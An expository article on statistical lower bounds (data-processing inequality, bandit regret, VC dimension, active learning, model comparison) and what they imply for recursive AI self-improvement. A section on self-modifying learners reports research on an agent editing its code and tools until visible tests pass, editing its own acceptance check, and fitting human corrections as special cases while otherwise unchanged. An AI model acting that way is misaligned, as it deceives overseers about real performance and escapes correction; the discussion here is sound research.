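# Lower bounds on samples and regret for learners that gather data from the world

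## What closed-loop arguments show and what lower bounds add

In statistics and machine learning, a lower bound is a theorem that no algorithm can learn something with less than a stated amount of data, or with less than a stated amount of loss along the way. Lower bounds apply to ordinary tasks, like deciding which of two drugs works better or whether a coin is fair. They hold for human statisticians, today's AI systems and any future system, because they limit what can be learned from a given number of observations, even with unlimited computing power.

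Lower bounds are relevant to the long-running question of whether AI could keep improving itself. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion", with each generation building a more capable successor. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, and some have tried to prove that it must stall. Their proofs tend to assume a closed loop, in which the training data, targets and judgements all come from the system's own current model. The proofs do not cover a system in open interaction, which chooses actions or queries, such as experiments, and receives answers that it did not generate. Lower bounds do apply to such a system.

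### The closed-loop argument

The older proofs measure a program by its algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* collects several. One, by Mahoney, shows that the nth program in a chain of self-improving programs has complexity of at most order log n. The first program and the number n are enough to recover the nth program by running the chain forward, and writing down n takes only about log n bits. The paper also reports a related claim that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. Both results assume that each program writes its successor without outside input. They also have little bearing on skill, since a very short program can play perfect chess if it has long enough to search.

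The current version of the argument uses information instead of program length. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits that an observer learns about X by seeing Y. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

For example, X could be a fair coin toss, Y a witness's report that is right 90% of the time, and Z a retelling that matches the report 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. The retelling matches the toss 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A more careful reteller would lose less information, but one who knows about the toss only from the report can't convey more than 0.53 bits about it.

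The proof uses two ways of splitting the information that Y and Z together carry about X: it equals I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), and it also equals I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where the bar means "once the observer knows". Someone who knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Hence I(X;Z) equals I(X;Y) minus I(X;Y|Z), and because I(X;Y|Z) is never negative, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a language model that trains on its own output. Let X be whatever in the world makes answers right or wrong, and let Zₜ be the model at generation t. The model generates synthetic data, and the next model learns from that data alone, so the chain is X → Zₜ → synthetic data → Zₜ₊₁, and I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ). The new model can have at most as much information about X as its predecessor, and it usually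 has less because samples are finite and training is imperfect. Li and colleagues saw something like this in a model that grades other models' answers. They had it infer its own grading criteria and trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed. They mention this as ongoing work and give no figures, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

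### How the claim narrowed

Zenil (2026) made the boldest use of this line of thought in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. In the paper's first version, each model's successor trains on a mixture of outside data (a share α) and the current model's own output (a share 1 − α). Zenil asserts that if α shrinks towards zero over the generations, the models must degenerate, losing diversity and drifting at random. Zenil adds that predictions of a technological singularity assume exactly this shrinkage, since they describe systems that need less and less from outside.

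In the September 2026 version, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim drop the claim that a vanishing share of real data forces collapse. In the simplest mixture model, each generation multiplies the gap between model and reality by 1 − α, where α is that generation's share of real data. If the shares run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t generations is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, so 99 generations remove 99% of it. If they run 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. The gap therefore closes even when the shares shrink towards zero, provided that they add up to infinity.

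Two weaker results still hold. The first uses the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which is central to the rest of the subject. For two distributions P and Q, it is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) when P generates the data, and it measures how quickly observations from P distinguish it from Q. It is zero only when the two are identical. When a successor R trains on unlimited data from its predecessor Q by the standard method for language models, its expected loss is a constant plus KL(Q,R), so the best possible successor is an exact copy of Q. The second result concerns finite data. If each generation learns only from N samples of the previous one, in a simple model with finitely many outcomes, a standard index of diversity falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average. Neither result is a universal law of collapse, but if the best possible successor is a copy, improvement requires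 something beyond this training process.

The revision also distinguishes autonomy, which means needing no humans, from epistemic closure, which means needing no evidence because the system's current beliefs determine what it generates, what it trains on and how it scores the result. The first version had conflated the two. A robotic laboratory could run for years without humans and still not be epistemically closed. The singularity predictions that the first version attacked require autonomy but not closure.

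In a small experiment in the revised paper, Zenil and co-authors compared closed and open learners on 48 targets, with 14 rounds of updating for each. Each target was a hidden rule, from a library of 11,250, that generated a string of bits, and the learner had to identify it starting from eight observed bits. The closed learner took each new bit from its own best guess. The two open learners took it from the true rule, one at a random position and the other at the position where the leading candidates disagreed most. The closed learner ended with 53.8% accuracy on the continuation of the string, roughly where it began, and found the exact rule for 2.1% of targets. The open learner that checked random positions reached 99.0% accuracy and found 87.5% of the rules, and the one that checked points of disagreement reached 100% on both. All three learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they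 had accepted, so you could not tell from internal consistency which of them was right.

So few answers were enough because they had no noise. Answers from the world usually have some. Identifying one rule in a library of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits of information. The learner started with eight bits, and each noiseless answer could supply at most one more. The learner that chose its questions needed about five rounds on average, which is close to the best possible.

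### Which premise fails

The inequality itself holds everywhere. What breaks, once a system looks outside itself, is the premise that the next model depends on the world only through the current one. Let S be an external signal that helps to decide what the next model learns. Li and colleagues show that the bound then becomes

I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ).

The last term is what the signal adds beyond what the model already has. A thermometer reading or an experimental result can make it positive. The win condition of a board game and the verdict of a proof checker, a program that accepts only valid proofs, are also independent of the model. But if the judge trains on the model's output and drifts along with it, the signal loses its independence, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loop closes again.

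Game rules and proof checkers differ from measurements because a learner can work out their consequences without new data. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, so a learner that knows the rules and has unlimited computing power can find it without seeing any games. A theorem that counts only observations therefore cannot show that this learner needs any. A learner with limited computing power may still lack the time to find the move. In Zenil's example, a list of 1,024 entries contains a single 1. The list fixes the position of the 1 completely, but a learner with time to inspect only half the entries gets on average 5.5 of the 10 bits needed to specify it. A closed system can therefore become more capable for a long while by computing on what it already has. But if existing data do not determine the boiling point of a new compound or the failure rate of a new chip, somebody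 has to measure it.

The remaining question is how much data must come from the world. The closed-loop papers do not answer it, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that their framework does not predict how many samples a given method needs.

### Ways of stating the price

Statisticians mainly measure how efficiently a learner learns by its sample complexity or its regret. Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to be within a tolerance ε of the best answer with probability at least 1 − δ. It suits a learner that studies first and acts later. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with acting optimally from the start, so it suits a learner that must act while it learns. Regret is usually studied in bandit problems, where the learner picks one of several options, called arms, on each trial and sees a noisy reward for that arm only. If one web page turns 5% of visitors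 into customers and another turns 4%, each visitor sent to the second page adds 0.01 lost sales to the regret, and a thousand such visitors add 10.

Bounds also differ in which problems they cover. A minimax bound limits what any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problem in a class. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, rederive the standard minimax bound for bandits. With K arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and T ≥ K trials, every strategy has a regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some problem. For ten arms and 100,000 trials, that is 50 units of reward. The hard problem in the proof is a set of coins that are all fair except one, which is slightly biased. The prover tunes the bias to K and T so that the learner notices it as late as possible.

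An instance-dependent bound applies to one particular problem and uses that problem's own features, such as the gap between the two best options. For two coins and T flips, any generally good strategy must flip the worse coin at least about ln T times divided by the KL divergence between the coins. With 100,000 flips, that is about 2,290 flips of the worse coin if the coins land heads 50% and 55% of the time, and six or seven if they land heads 10% and 90% of the time. These figures hold only in the limit of very long runs. Garivier and colleagues simulated a well-known strategy on six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%, and its regret stayed well below the lower bound until T became enormous. They show that regret grows almost linearly at first, because no strategy has enough data yet to prefer one arm to another.

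Bayesian regret averages over problems drawn from a prior distribution, which represents what the learner can expect before it starts. A strategy's worst-case regret is at least as large as its average regret, so a lower bound on Bayesian regret under a single prior is also a minimax lower bound. A minimax lower bound may not hold for Bayesian regret, because a learner whose prior puts little weight on the hard problems can do far better on average than in the worst case.

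### A lower bound proved in full

The standard way to prove a lower bound is the two-point method. The prover picks two possible worlds that call for different answers but produce similar data, and shows that a learner with too little data must often confuse them.

Consider two equally likely worlds, P and Q. In P, a coin is fair, and in Q, it lands heads with probability 0.5 + Δ. A learner sees n flips and guesses which world it is in, using any rule. Suppose its average probability of error is at most δ.

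Take any possible record x of n flips. On seeing x the learner names one world, and it is wrong if the other is true. So x adds at least the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) to the sum of the two error probabilities. Write M for the total of these smaller values over all records, so that the two error probabilities add up to at least M. The larger values then add up to 2 − M, which is at most 2. Now consider the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all records. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most the total of the smaller values times the total of the larger ones, hence at most 2M. The same sum is also the average of √(Q(x)/P(x)) when P generates the data, and since the exponential function is convex, this average is at least exp(−KL(P,Q)/2). Squaring and combining the two facts gives M ≥ ½·exp(−KL(P,Q)). The average error is half the sum of the two errors, so

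δ ≥ ¼·exp(−KL(P,Q)).

This is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, in the form in which *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states it. It remains to work out the divergence. The flips are independent, so the divergence of the whole record is n times that of a single flip, and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / KL(one flip).

In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) calculates the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one for a single flip. In the present notation it is −½·ln(1 − 4Δ²), which is close to 2Δ² when Δ is small. When Δ = 0.05, the divergence is 0.005025. For an error rate of 5%, the numerator is ln 5, or about 1.61, so the learner needs about 320 flips. When Δ = 0.01, it needs about 8,000, roughly 25 times as many, because the divergence shrinks approximately with the square of Δ.

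Older proofs often use Pinsker's inequality to relate divergence to error instead. For Δ = 0.05, it gives almost the same answer at 5% error, 322 flips, but at 0.1% error it gives only 396, where the argument above gives about 1,100. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) explains that Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the divergence reaches 2, so it can't capture how many more flips a very small error requires.

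A second proof gives a stronger bound and shows where it comes from. By the data-processing inequality for KL divergence, no summary of a record can separate two worlds better than the record itself, and the learner's verdict is such a summary. If the learner is right at least 95% of the time in each world, it answers "fair" with probability at least 0.95 in one and at most 0.05 in the other. The verdict therefore behaves like a coin whose bias depends on the world, and the divergence between its two distributions is at least 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65. The record's divergence must be at least as large, which takes 527 flips when Δ = 0.05. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use the same reduction to coins for a wide range of lower bounds.

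Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove that this second bound also holds for the expected number of flips when the learner can stop at any time. The table compares both bounds with the number of flips that suffices for an ordinary fixed-length test, all at 5% error.

| Edge Δ | KL per flip | First bound | Second bound (expected flips) | Ordinary test succeeds with about |
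|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0204 | 79 | 130 | 270 |
| 0.05 | 0.00503 | 320 | 527 | 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 0.000200 | 8,050 | 13,250 | 27,060 |

Part of the remaining gap exists because a learner that stops as soon as the evidence is clear needs fewer flips on average than one that fixes the number in advance. For bell-curve data with very small error rates, Kaufmann and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of four. The rest of the gap comes from a little slack in the proofs. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives, to within a constant factor, the number of samples needed to tell apart two fully specified distributions. It uses the Hellinger divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. For coins, this divergence also shrinks with the square of the edge Δ, so no future algorithm can reduce the number of flips from order 1/Δ² to order 1/Δ.

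### When the learner chooses its trials

Someone flipping a coin has no choices to make, but a scientist, or an AI system that runs experiments, can choose each trial based on the earlier ones. Choosing well helps, but only up to a limit that can be written in one line.

Suppose again that there are two possible worlds, and that each option a gives results with a divergence KLₐ between them. The record now contains the choices as well as the results. Garivier and colleagues build up its divergence one round at a time. The learner chooses by the same rule in both worlds, since it does not know which one it is in, so its choice adds nothing beyond what the past already contained. The result adds the divergence of the option it chose. Over the whole run,

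KL(record) = the sum, over options a, of (expected trials of a) × KLₐ.

The verdict is still computed from the record, so this sum must still reach 2.65 for 95% reliability. Kaufmann and colleagues extend the requirement to learners that also decide when to stop, and use it to derive bounds for finding the best of several options. A developer faces this problem when testing whether a new system beats the old one.

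Suppose a laboratory has a crude test with a divergence of 0.005 per trial and a precise one with a divergence of 0.5. To reach the required total of 2.65, it needs about 530 trials of the crude test, six of the precise one, or a mixture of the two. A more intelligent learner can greatly reduce the number of trials by inventing the precise test or noticing that it exists, but it can't go below 2.65 divided by the divergence of the best test available. An option that behaves identically in both worlds adds nothing to the total, however often the learner tries it.

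Closed-loop training is a special case of this formula. Once the current model is fixed, a sample from it has the same distribution whichever world is the true one. Its divergence is therefore zero, so such samples add nothing to the sum, and no number of them can reach 2.65. This agrees with the earlier argument because mutual information is an average of KL divergences and both results rely on the data-processing inequality. That inequality keeps the total from growing in a closed loop. It also limits how much each trial can add in open interaction, which sets a minimum number of trials for a given degree of certainty.

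### What a lower bound leaves open

Each of these theorems applies to a stated class of problems and a stated source of data, and a learner may be able to change either. Real problems are often easier than the worst case. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.51 per flip from a fair one, so five or six flips can be enough to tell them apart.

Extra structure can change the form of a bound as well as its size. In an ordinary bandit, regret grows with the logarithm of time, because the learner can never rule out that an arm it has rarely tried is the best. Garivier and colleagues recount that if the learner knows in advance what the best arm pays but not which arm it is, its regret can stay below a fixed limit however long it plays. The learner can stop looking once it has found an arm that pays that much.

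The 527 flips include any whose results the learner was given at the start, so a learner given 400 relevant results needs only 127 more flips. An AI system that has read the scientific literature starts with a very large amount of information. How much of it is relevant to the next question varies from case to case, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

Finally, the bounds apply to the number of trials, and the time a trial takes varies enormously. A computer can run a short program eight thousand times in seconds, but recruiting and following eight thousand patients in a drug trial takes years, however capable the system that designed the trial. Much of the dispute over whether data needs would slow AI that improves AI is about whether the important experiments are more like the program runs or the drug trial.

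## Learning a rule from labelled examples

A learner with a coin has two possible worlds to choose between, but most learning problems have far more. For example, a program may have to learn a rule for classifying medical scans as normal or abnormal from scans that doctors have labelled. The number of labels it needs depends on how varied the candidate rules are, how accurate the result must be and whether any candidate classifies every scan correctly.

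The standard model of this problem is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner sees labelled examples drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. Given a class of candidate rules, it must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class. It must do this for every distribution, so the bounds below are minimax bounds.

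### The VC dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexibly a class of rules can label examples. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of marking them positive or negative, some rule in the class produces exactly those marks. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The number of rules in a class is a poor measure of flexibility, since even a simple class like "a temperature above t is a fever" contains infinitely many rules, one for each value of t.

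Fever thresholds can label a single reading of 38° either way. But no threshold makes 37° a fever and 39° healthy, so thresholds can't shatter two points, and d = 1. Rules that mark an interval as positive, such as a range of healthy heart rates, can shatter two points but not three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so d = 2.

### How many random examples a learner needs

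Suppose that some rule in the class is perfect. In the worst case, any learner then needs a number of examples of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Ehrenfeucht and co-authors proved this in 1989, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026). The proof starts from d points that the class shatters. One point has probability 1 − 8ε, the others share the remaining 8ε equally, and a fair coin flip determines the label of each of these rarer points. Because the class shatters the points, some rule in it fits all the labels perfectly.

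With d = 101 and ε = 1%, there are 100 rare points, which together make up 8% of examples. Of 625 random examples, about 50 land on rare points, so on average at least 50 rare points remain unseen. The labels the learner has seen carry no information about the labels of these points, so it has to guess and gets about 25 wrong, which is 2% of all examples and twice the permitted error. Since its error on the rare points can't exceed 8%, an average of 2% means it misses the 1% target at least one time in seven. The same calculation for any d and ε shows that (d − 1)/(16ε) examples are too few.

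*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) reaches the same bound by counting bits, much as the closed-loop argument does. The learner must recover most of the d − 1 bits that label the rare points, and a random example reveals one of these bits with probability only 8ε.

The log(1/δ) term comes from considering two rules that differ only on one case, which occurs with probability just over ε. A learner that has not seen this case must guess between them. For ε = 1%, the learner needs about 230 examples to bring the chance of a wrong guess below 5%.

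If no rule in the class is perfect, the bound rises to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Ignoring constants, for d = 100 and ε = 1% this is a million examples instead of 10,000. The bound rises for the same reason as in the coin problem. Suppose d shattered points are equally common, and each label is a coin flip with a bias of 2ε in an unknown direction. A learner that mistakes the direction for a quarter of the points loses ε in accuracy. Finding each of the d directions takes order 1/ε² flips. Both bounds are nearly tight. *Noise in Classification* (2020) describes it as surprising that the VC dimension also determines how many examples are enough.

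A learner may need on the order of 1/ε² examples even when the labels are not random. Ben-David and colleagues study the case where the input determines the label, but by a rule too complicated for the learner's class. For example, a detailed scan may settle whether an abnormality is present, but only by such a rule. When there is no limit on how many inputs two rules in the class can disagree on, as with thresholds, the log(1/δ)/ε² term remains, and for some classes the d/ε² term does too. This is because a learner that never sees the same input twice cannot tell an irregular labelling from noise. When any two rules disagree on at most K inputs, the learner can memorise the labels it has seen, and about K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε examples are enough for a fixed δ, up to logarithmic factors.

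### When the learner chooses what to label

Labelling examples is often more expensive than collecting them. A hospital, for example, may have many scans but few radiologists to label them. In active learning, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled examples and chooses which ones to have labelled.

A learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 using labels that contain no errors. After n randomly chosen points are labelled, the threshold must lie between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. This gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so locating the threshold to within ε takes about 1/ε labels. A learner that always requests the label of the gap's midpoint halves the gap each time and needs about log₂(1/ε) labels. For ε = 0.1%, that is ten labels instead of about a thousand. No strategy does much better, because each label provides at most one bit and picking out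 one of 1,000 positions takes about ten bits.

Letting the learner choose queries doesn't remove the dependence on d, however. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) considers Valiant's original model, in which the learner can ask queries as well as draw examples. The learner needs at least (d − 1)/9 queries and examples in total. On a shattered set, the label of one point gives no information about the others, so the learner has to get the labels of a large share of them.

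For some classes, choosing which points to label doesn't remove the 1/ε dependence either, even without noise. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, explain why with intervals. If the line is divided into n cells and exactly one is positive, a negative answer rules out only the queried cell and doesn't show whether the positive one is to its left or right. The learner may therefore need order n queries to reach an error of about 1/n.

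*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) measures this difficulty with the star number. This is the largest number of points for which the class contains a base rule and, for each point, another rule that disagrees with the base rule at that point and at none of the others. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. Without noise, a learner choosing which points to label from a pool needs order log(1/ε) labels if the star number is finite and at least order 1/ε if it is infinite. If the learner knows that the interval covers at least a tenth of the line, the star number drops to between 20 and 22. The learner can then find the interval by asking for labels at about ten evenly spaced points, and locate its ends by bisection.

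A learner may also be able to invent its own examples, which makes a large difference when the rule is a straight line that divides a plane in two. If the pool consists of points on a circle, a line can cut off any one of them, so learning from the pool alone is as hard as finding the single positive cell. Wang and Dughmi show that asking about points outside the pool brings the number of questions back down to log(1/ε).

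| Rule to learn, without noise | Random labels | Chosen from a pool | Invented by the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a line | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Line dividing a plane | 1/ε | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Interval on a line | 1/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |

People may be unable to label an invented example that would never occur naturally, but they may find a different kind of question easier to answer. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* considers rules given by the sign of a polynomial. For these rules, choosing which examples to label already stops helping at degree two. The paper proposes asking about the polynomial's slope as well as its sign. In medicine, this could mean asking whether a patient is getting better.

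The 1/ε in the result for intervals also depends on the worst case, which lets the interval shrink along with ε. Hanneke (2012) proves in *Activized Learning* that without noise, for any fixed target and distribution, choosing which points to label eventually needs fewer labels than labelling random points. For example, if the interval covers 5% of the line, about 20 random labels are enough to find it, however small ε is, and bisection can then locate its endpoints.

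### What noisy labels cost

Noise can remove most of the benefit of choosing which examples to label. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that if the best rule has an error rate of η, a learner that makes this choice may still need on the order of η²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, raised this bound to dη²/ε². They again use a shattered set with one common point and d − 1 rare ones. The common point's label is certain, while each rare point's label is random with a slight bias.

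For η = 10% and ε = 1%, the rare points make up 24% of examples, and each has its likelier label 58% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the best rule, the learner must identify the likelier label for at least three quarters of the rare points. By the two-point method, doing so for a single point with 95% reliability takes at least 47 answers on average, and this minimum rises to about 3,450 for ε = 0.1%. The learner can avoid asking about the common point, but it still needs repeated answers at the rare points because their labels are random.

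Random examples mostly land on the common point, so learning from them takes order dη/ε² labels in this construction. Choosing which examples to label therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/η, which is ten when the best rule is wrong 10% of the time. Hanneke later proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that, for every class, choosing shrinks the main term in the number of labels in proportion to the best error rate. Choosing therefore helps with intervals when labels are noisy, even though it doesn't help with them in the noiseless worst case.

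Where the noise falls also matters. Suppose each label near a threshold independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. A learner can ask each question seven times and take the majority answer. Ten steps of bisection then take 70 labels, and all ten majorities are right with a probability of about 97%. Hanneke and Yang prove more generally that noise does not bring back the 1/ε² term for thresholds if the chance of a wrong label stays below 50% by a fixed margin. The term returns when the labels that decide the outcome are close to coin flips, as when a learner needs to know which of two almost equally good answers people prefer.

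In practice, the savings are useful but far from exponential. Beygelzimer and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s using less than a third of the 2,000 available labels, and it performed about as well as one trained on all of them. On five other standard datasets, another version of their method used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate ranged from 0.8 percentage points higher than with full labelling to 3.1 points lower.

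### A learner that changes its own class of rules

All these results assume a fixed class of rules, but a self-modifying system can enlarge its class, for example by adding features, memory or tools. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) extend the theory to such systems in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They define the policy-reachable family as the union of all classes that a system could reach under its policy for accepting changes to itself. They prove that some finite number of examples is enough for every distribution if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension.

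The proof applies the classical bounds to the union. If the union has infinite VC dimension, the shattered-set construction works for every d, and no number of examples is enough. Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately would not help. A class with a single rule has VC dimension zero, but if the system can move from any such class to any other, the union contains every rule and its VC dimension is unlimited.

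Wang and colleagues give the example of a system that labels points between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. It can switch its training algorithm, which leaves the class of rules unchanged, or raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever its own measure of success improves. Polynomials of degree k have VC dimension k + 1. Suppose the system has 100 examples whose labels are fair coin flips. Raising the degree never worsens the best available fit, and at degree 99 the fit is perfect. The resulting rule still predicts new labels no better than chance. Wang and colleagues see the same risk in a coding agent that keeps editing its code and tools until the visible tests pass.

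Other kinds of self-modification do not change which classes are learnable. A better training algorithm can't make a class of infinite VC dimension learnable for every distribution, and moving to another general-purpose computer changes the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

Wang and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. Before looking at a separate validation set, the developer fixes a large family of rules with VC dimension at most K, and the system may only use rules from that family. The system may then adopt a change only if it lowers error on the validation set by at least 2ε_V + τ. With high probability, validation error is within ε_V of true error for every rule in the family. The validation errors of the old and new rules can therefore each be off by at most ε_V, so every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 30%, the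 best rule in the family has 10% error, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes.

The scheme needs a large validation set, because ε_V is of order √((K + log(1/δ))/n) for n examples. Ignoring constants, reaching ε_V = 1% with K = 100 takes about a million labels, and doubling K roughly doubles that number. A system can therefore keep growing under this rule if its supply of data grows in proportion. The scheme also fails if the system can edit the check itself, so Wang and colleagues require that the check be fixed, enforced from outside or protected by a further check.

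These results show less about real self-improving systems than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues do not show that ordinary systems would cross the boundary. Their proof that a system keeps expanding until learning fails assumes that the system values capacity for its own sake. They also assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, and they acknowledge that adaptively gathered data would need different mathematics. A system in open interaction gathers much of its data adaptively. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the idea to human oversight in a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They argue that a system whose capacity outgrows the corrections it receives could fit those corrections as special cases and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

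### Why large neural networks learn anyway

One objection to these bounds is that they fail to explain why ordinary neural networks work, so it's unclear why they should matter for self-improving ones. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Zhang and co-authors, in which deep neural networks fitted their training data almost perfectly even when the labels were completely random. A class that can fit every labelling of its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so the theory gives no guarantee about its performance on new examples. Yet large networks trained on correct labels do well on new examples.

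The bounds describe the worst case, so they guarantee only that some distribution defeats the learner. Random labelling produces such a distribution. If a coin flip permanently fixes each image's label, a network can memorise the labels of the images it has seen but can only guess the rest, as in the shattered-set proof. Real labels have far more structure. Photographs of cats resemble one another, so the label of one photograph helps predict the labels of many others.

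*Noise in Classification* likewise observes that everyday applications rarely resemble the worst cases, and that learners need considerably fewer examples under extra assumptions about the noise. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* lets the constants in a guarantee depend on the distribution, which changes the achievable rates significantly. The interval covering 5% of the line is a small example of the same effect.

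This answer also weakens the case for treating the capacity boundary as a limit on AI. If real tasks are easier than the worst case, d/ε does not predict how much data a future system will need, and a system that crosses the boundary may still learn well. Wang and colleagues accept that large models often succeed because the data are benign and because training tends to favour rules that generalise. They claim only that a system that keeps enlarging itself loses any guarantee that holds for every distribution.

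A developer without such a guarantee can still measure a system's error rate on fresh examples. The number of examples needed to test one finished rule does not depend on the VC dimension. About 18,400 labelled examples are enough to measure its error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the network.

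## Testing whether a new system beats the old one

To choose between a new system and the one it would replace, a developer only needs to know which is better, not exactly how good each one is. Confirming a large improvement takes few trials, but when the two systems perform almost equally well, finding the better one can take thousands.

Testing whether a new system beats the old one is the smallest case of best-arm identification, the problem of finding which of several options, called arms, has the highest mean reward. Here the two arms are the old system and the new one. In each trial, the tester runs one of them on a task drawn at random from a fixed population and records a success or a failure. The tester may stop after any trial and name a winner, and must be right with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the two success rates are. This is the fixed-confidence version of the problem.

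### The cost of confirming a small lead

Kaufmann and colleagues compare the true world, in which the successor is better, with a rival world in which the incumbent is better. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of trials of the two systems, and let KL₁ and KL₂ be the divergences between each system's results in the two worlds. Then

E[N₁]·KL₁ + E[N₂]·KL₂ ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ),

where E denotes an expected value and kl(δ, 1 − δ) stands for (1 − 2δ)·ln((1 − δ)/δ). At 5% error, this is the 2.65 of the coin problem.

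The inequality holds for every rival world, so the world that is hardest to rule out gives the strongest bound. Suppose the successor leads by Δ and results follow bell curves with variance σ². Moving a system's mean by some distance then produces a divergence of that distance squared, divided by 2σ². One rival world lowers the successor's mean by Δ, to just below the incumbent's, and another raises the incumbent's mean by Δ. Together these two worlds show that the tester needs at least 4σ²/Δ² × 2.65 trials. A third world gives a bound twice as strong. It moves both means to the midpoint and just reverses their order, so that each system moves only Δ/2. Every trial then has a divergence of Δ²/(8σ²), and the expected total number of trials is at least

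(8σ²/Δ²) × kl(δ, 1 − δ).

Halving the lead therefore quadruples the cost.

Suppose the old system succeeds on 60% of tasks and the new one on 62%. At the average success rate of 61%, a success-or-failure result has a variance of 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.238, so 8σ²/Δ² is about 4,760. Kaufmann and colleagues usually replace kl(δ, 1 − δ) with the simpler and slightly smaller ln(1/(2.4δ)), which is 2.12 at 5% error. The minimum is then about 10,000 runs, or 5,000 of each system. Using the exact value of kl(δ, 1 − δ), 2.65, raises the minimum to 12,600, but the figures below use 2.12. The calculation assumes that each system gets its own random tasks, runs are independent, and a bell curve approximates the results well.

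The same formula gives only about 90 runs for a jump from 60% to 80%. A two-point difference is also easier to detect when success rates are near 100%, because results vary less there. If the systems succeed on 96% and 98% of tasks, the minimum is about 1,200 runs.

A tester who knew that the gap was at least two points would need fewer than 10,000 runs, because running each system about 3,200 times and picking the one with more successes would be right 95% of the time. The higher figure applies to a tester who doesn't know this and must also be right when the gap is a tenth of a point. That tester can't stop before ruling out a tiny lead for the old system.

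Stopping early also requires a stricter threshold. A threshold that is safe for a single look at the results is too lenient for a tester who checks them after every trial, because the results then have many chances to cross it by luck. Kaufmann and colleagues saw this in simulations of close contests. They prove that a stricter threshold is safe, but in the 60% against 62% example it would take nearly 50,000 runs. Their rule matches the lower bound only as the allowed error rate approaches zero.

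### Giving both systems the same tasks

If each system gets its own tasks, one may get easier tasks than the other. Giving both systems the same tasks removes this source of noise. Only the tasks where their results differ then affect the comparison.

Suppose 6% of the tasks are solved only by the successor and 4% only by the incumbent. The successor still leads by two points, but the systems disagree on only 10% of tasks. Score each task as +1 if only the successor solves it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. These scores have a variance of about 0.10. In the hardest rival world, both shares are 5%, and each pair of runs has a divergence of Δ²/(2 × 0.10), or 0.002. Dividing 2.12 by this gives a minimum of about 1,060 tasks, or 2,120 runs, roughly a fifth as many as before. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 48% of tasks, and pairing would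 not reduce the number of runs needed.

The saving therefore depends on how similar the systems are. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a version compressed to use less memory. The median pair disagreed on 12% of items, and pairing reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 4.2. The factor ranged from 2.3 to 14.7 on individual benchmarks.

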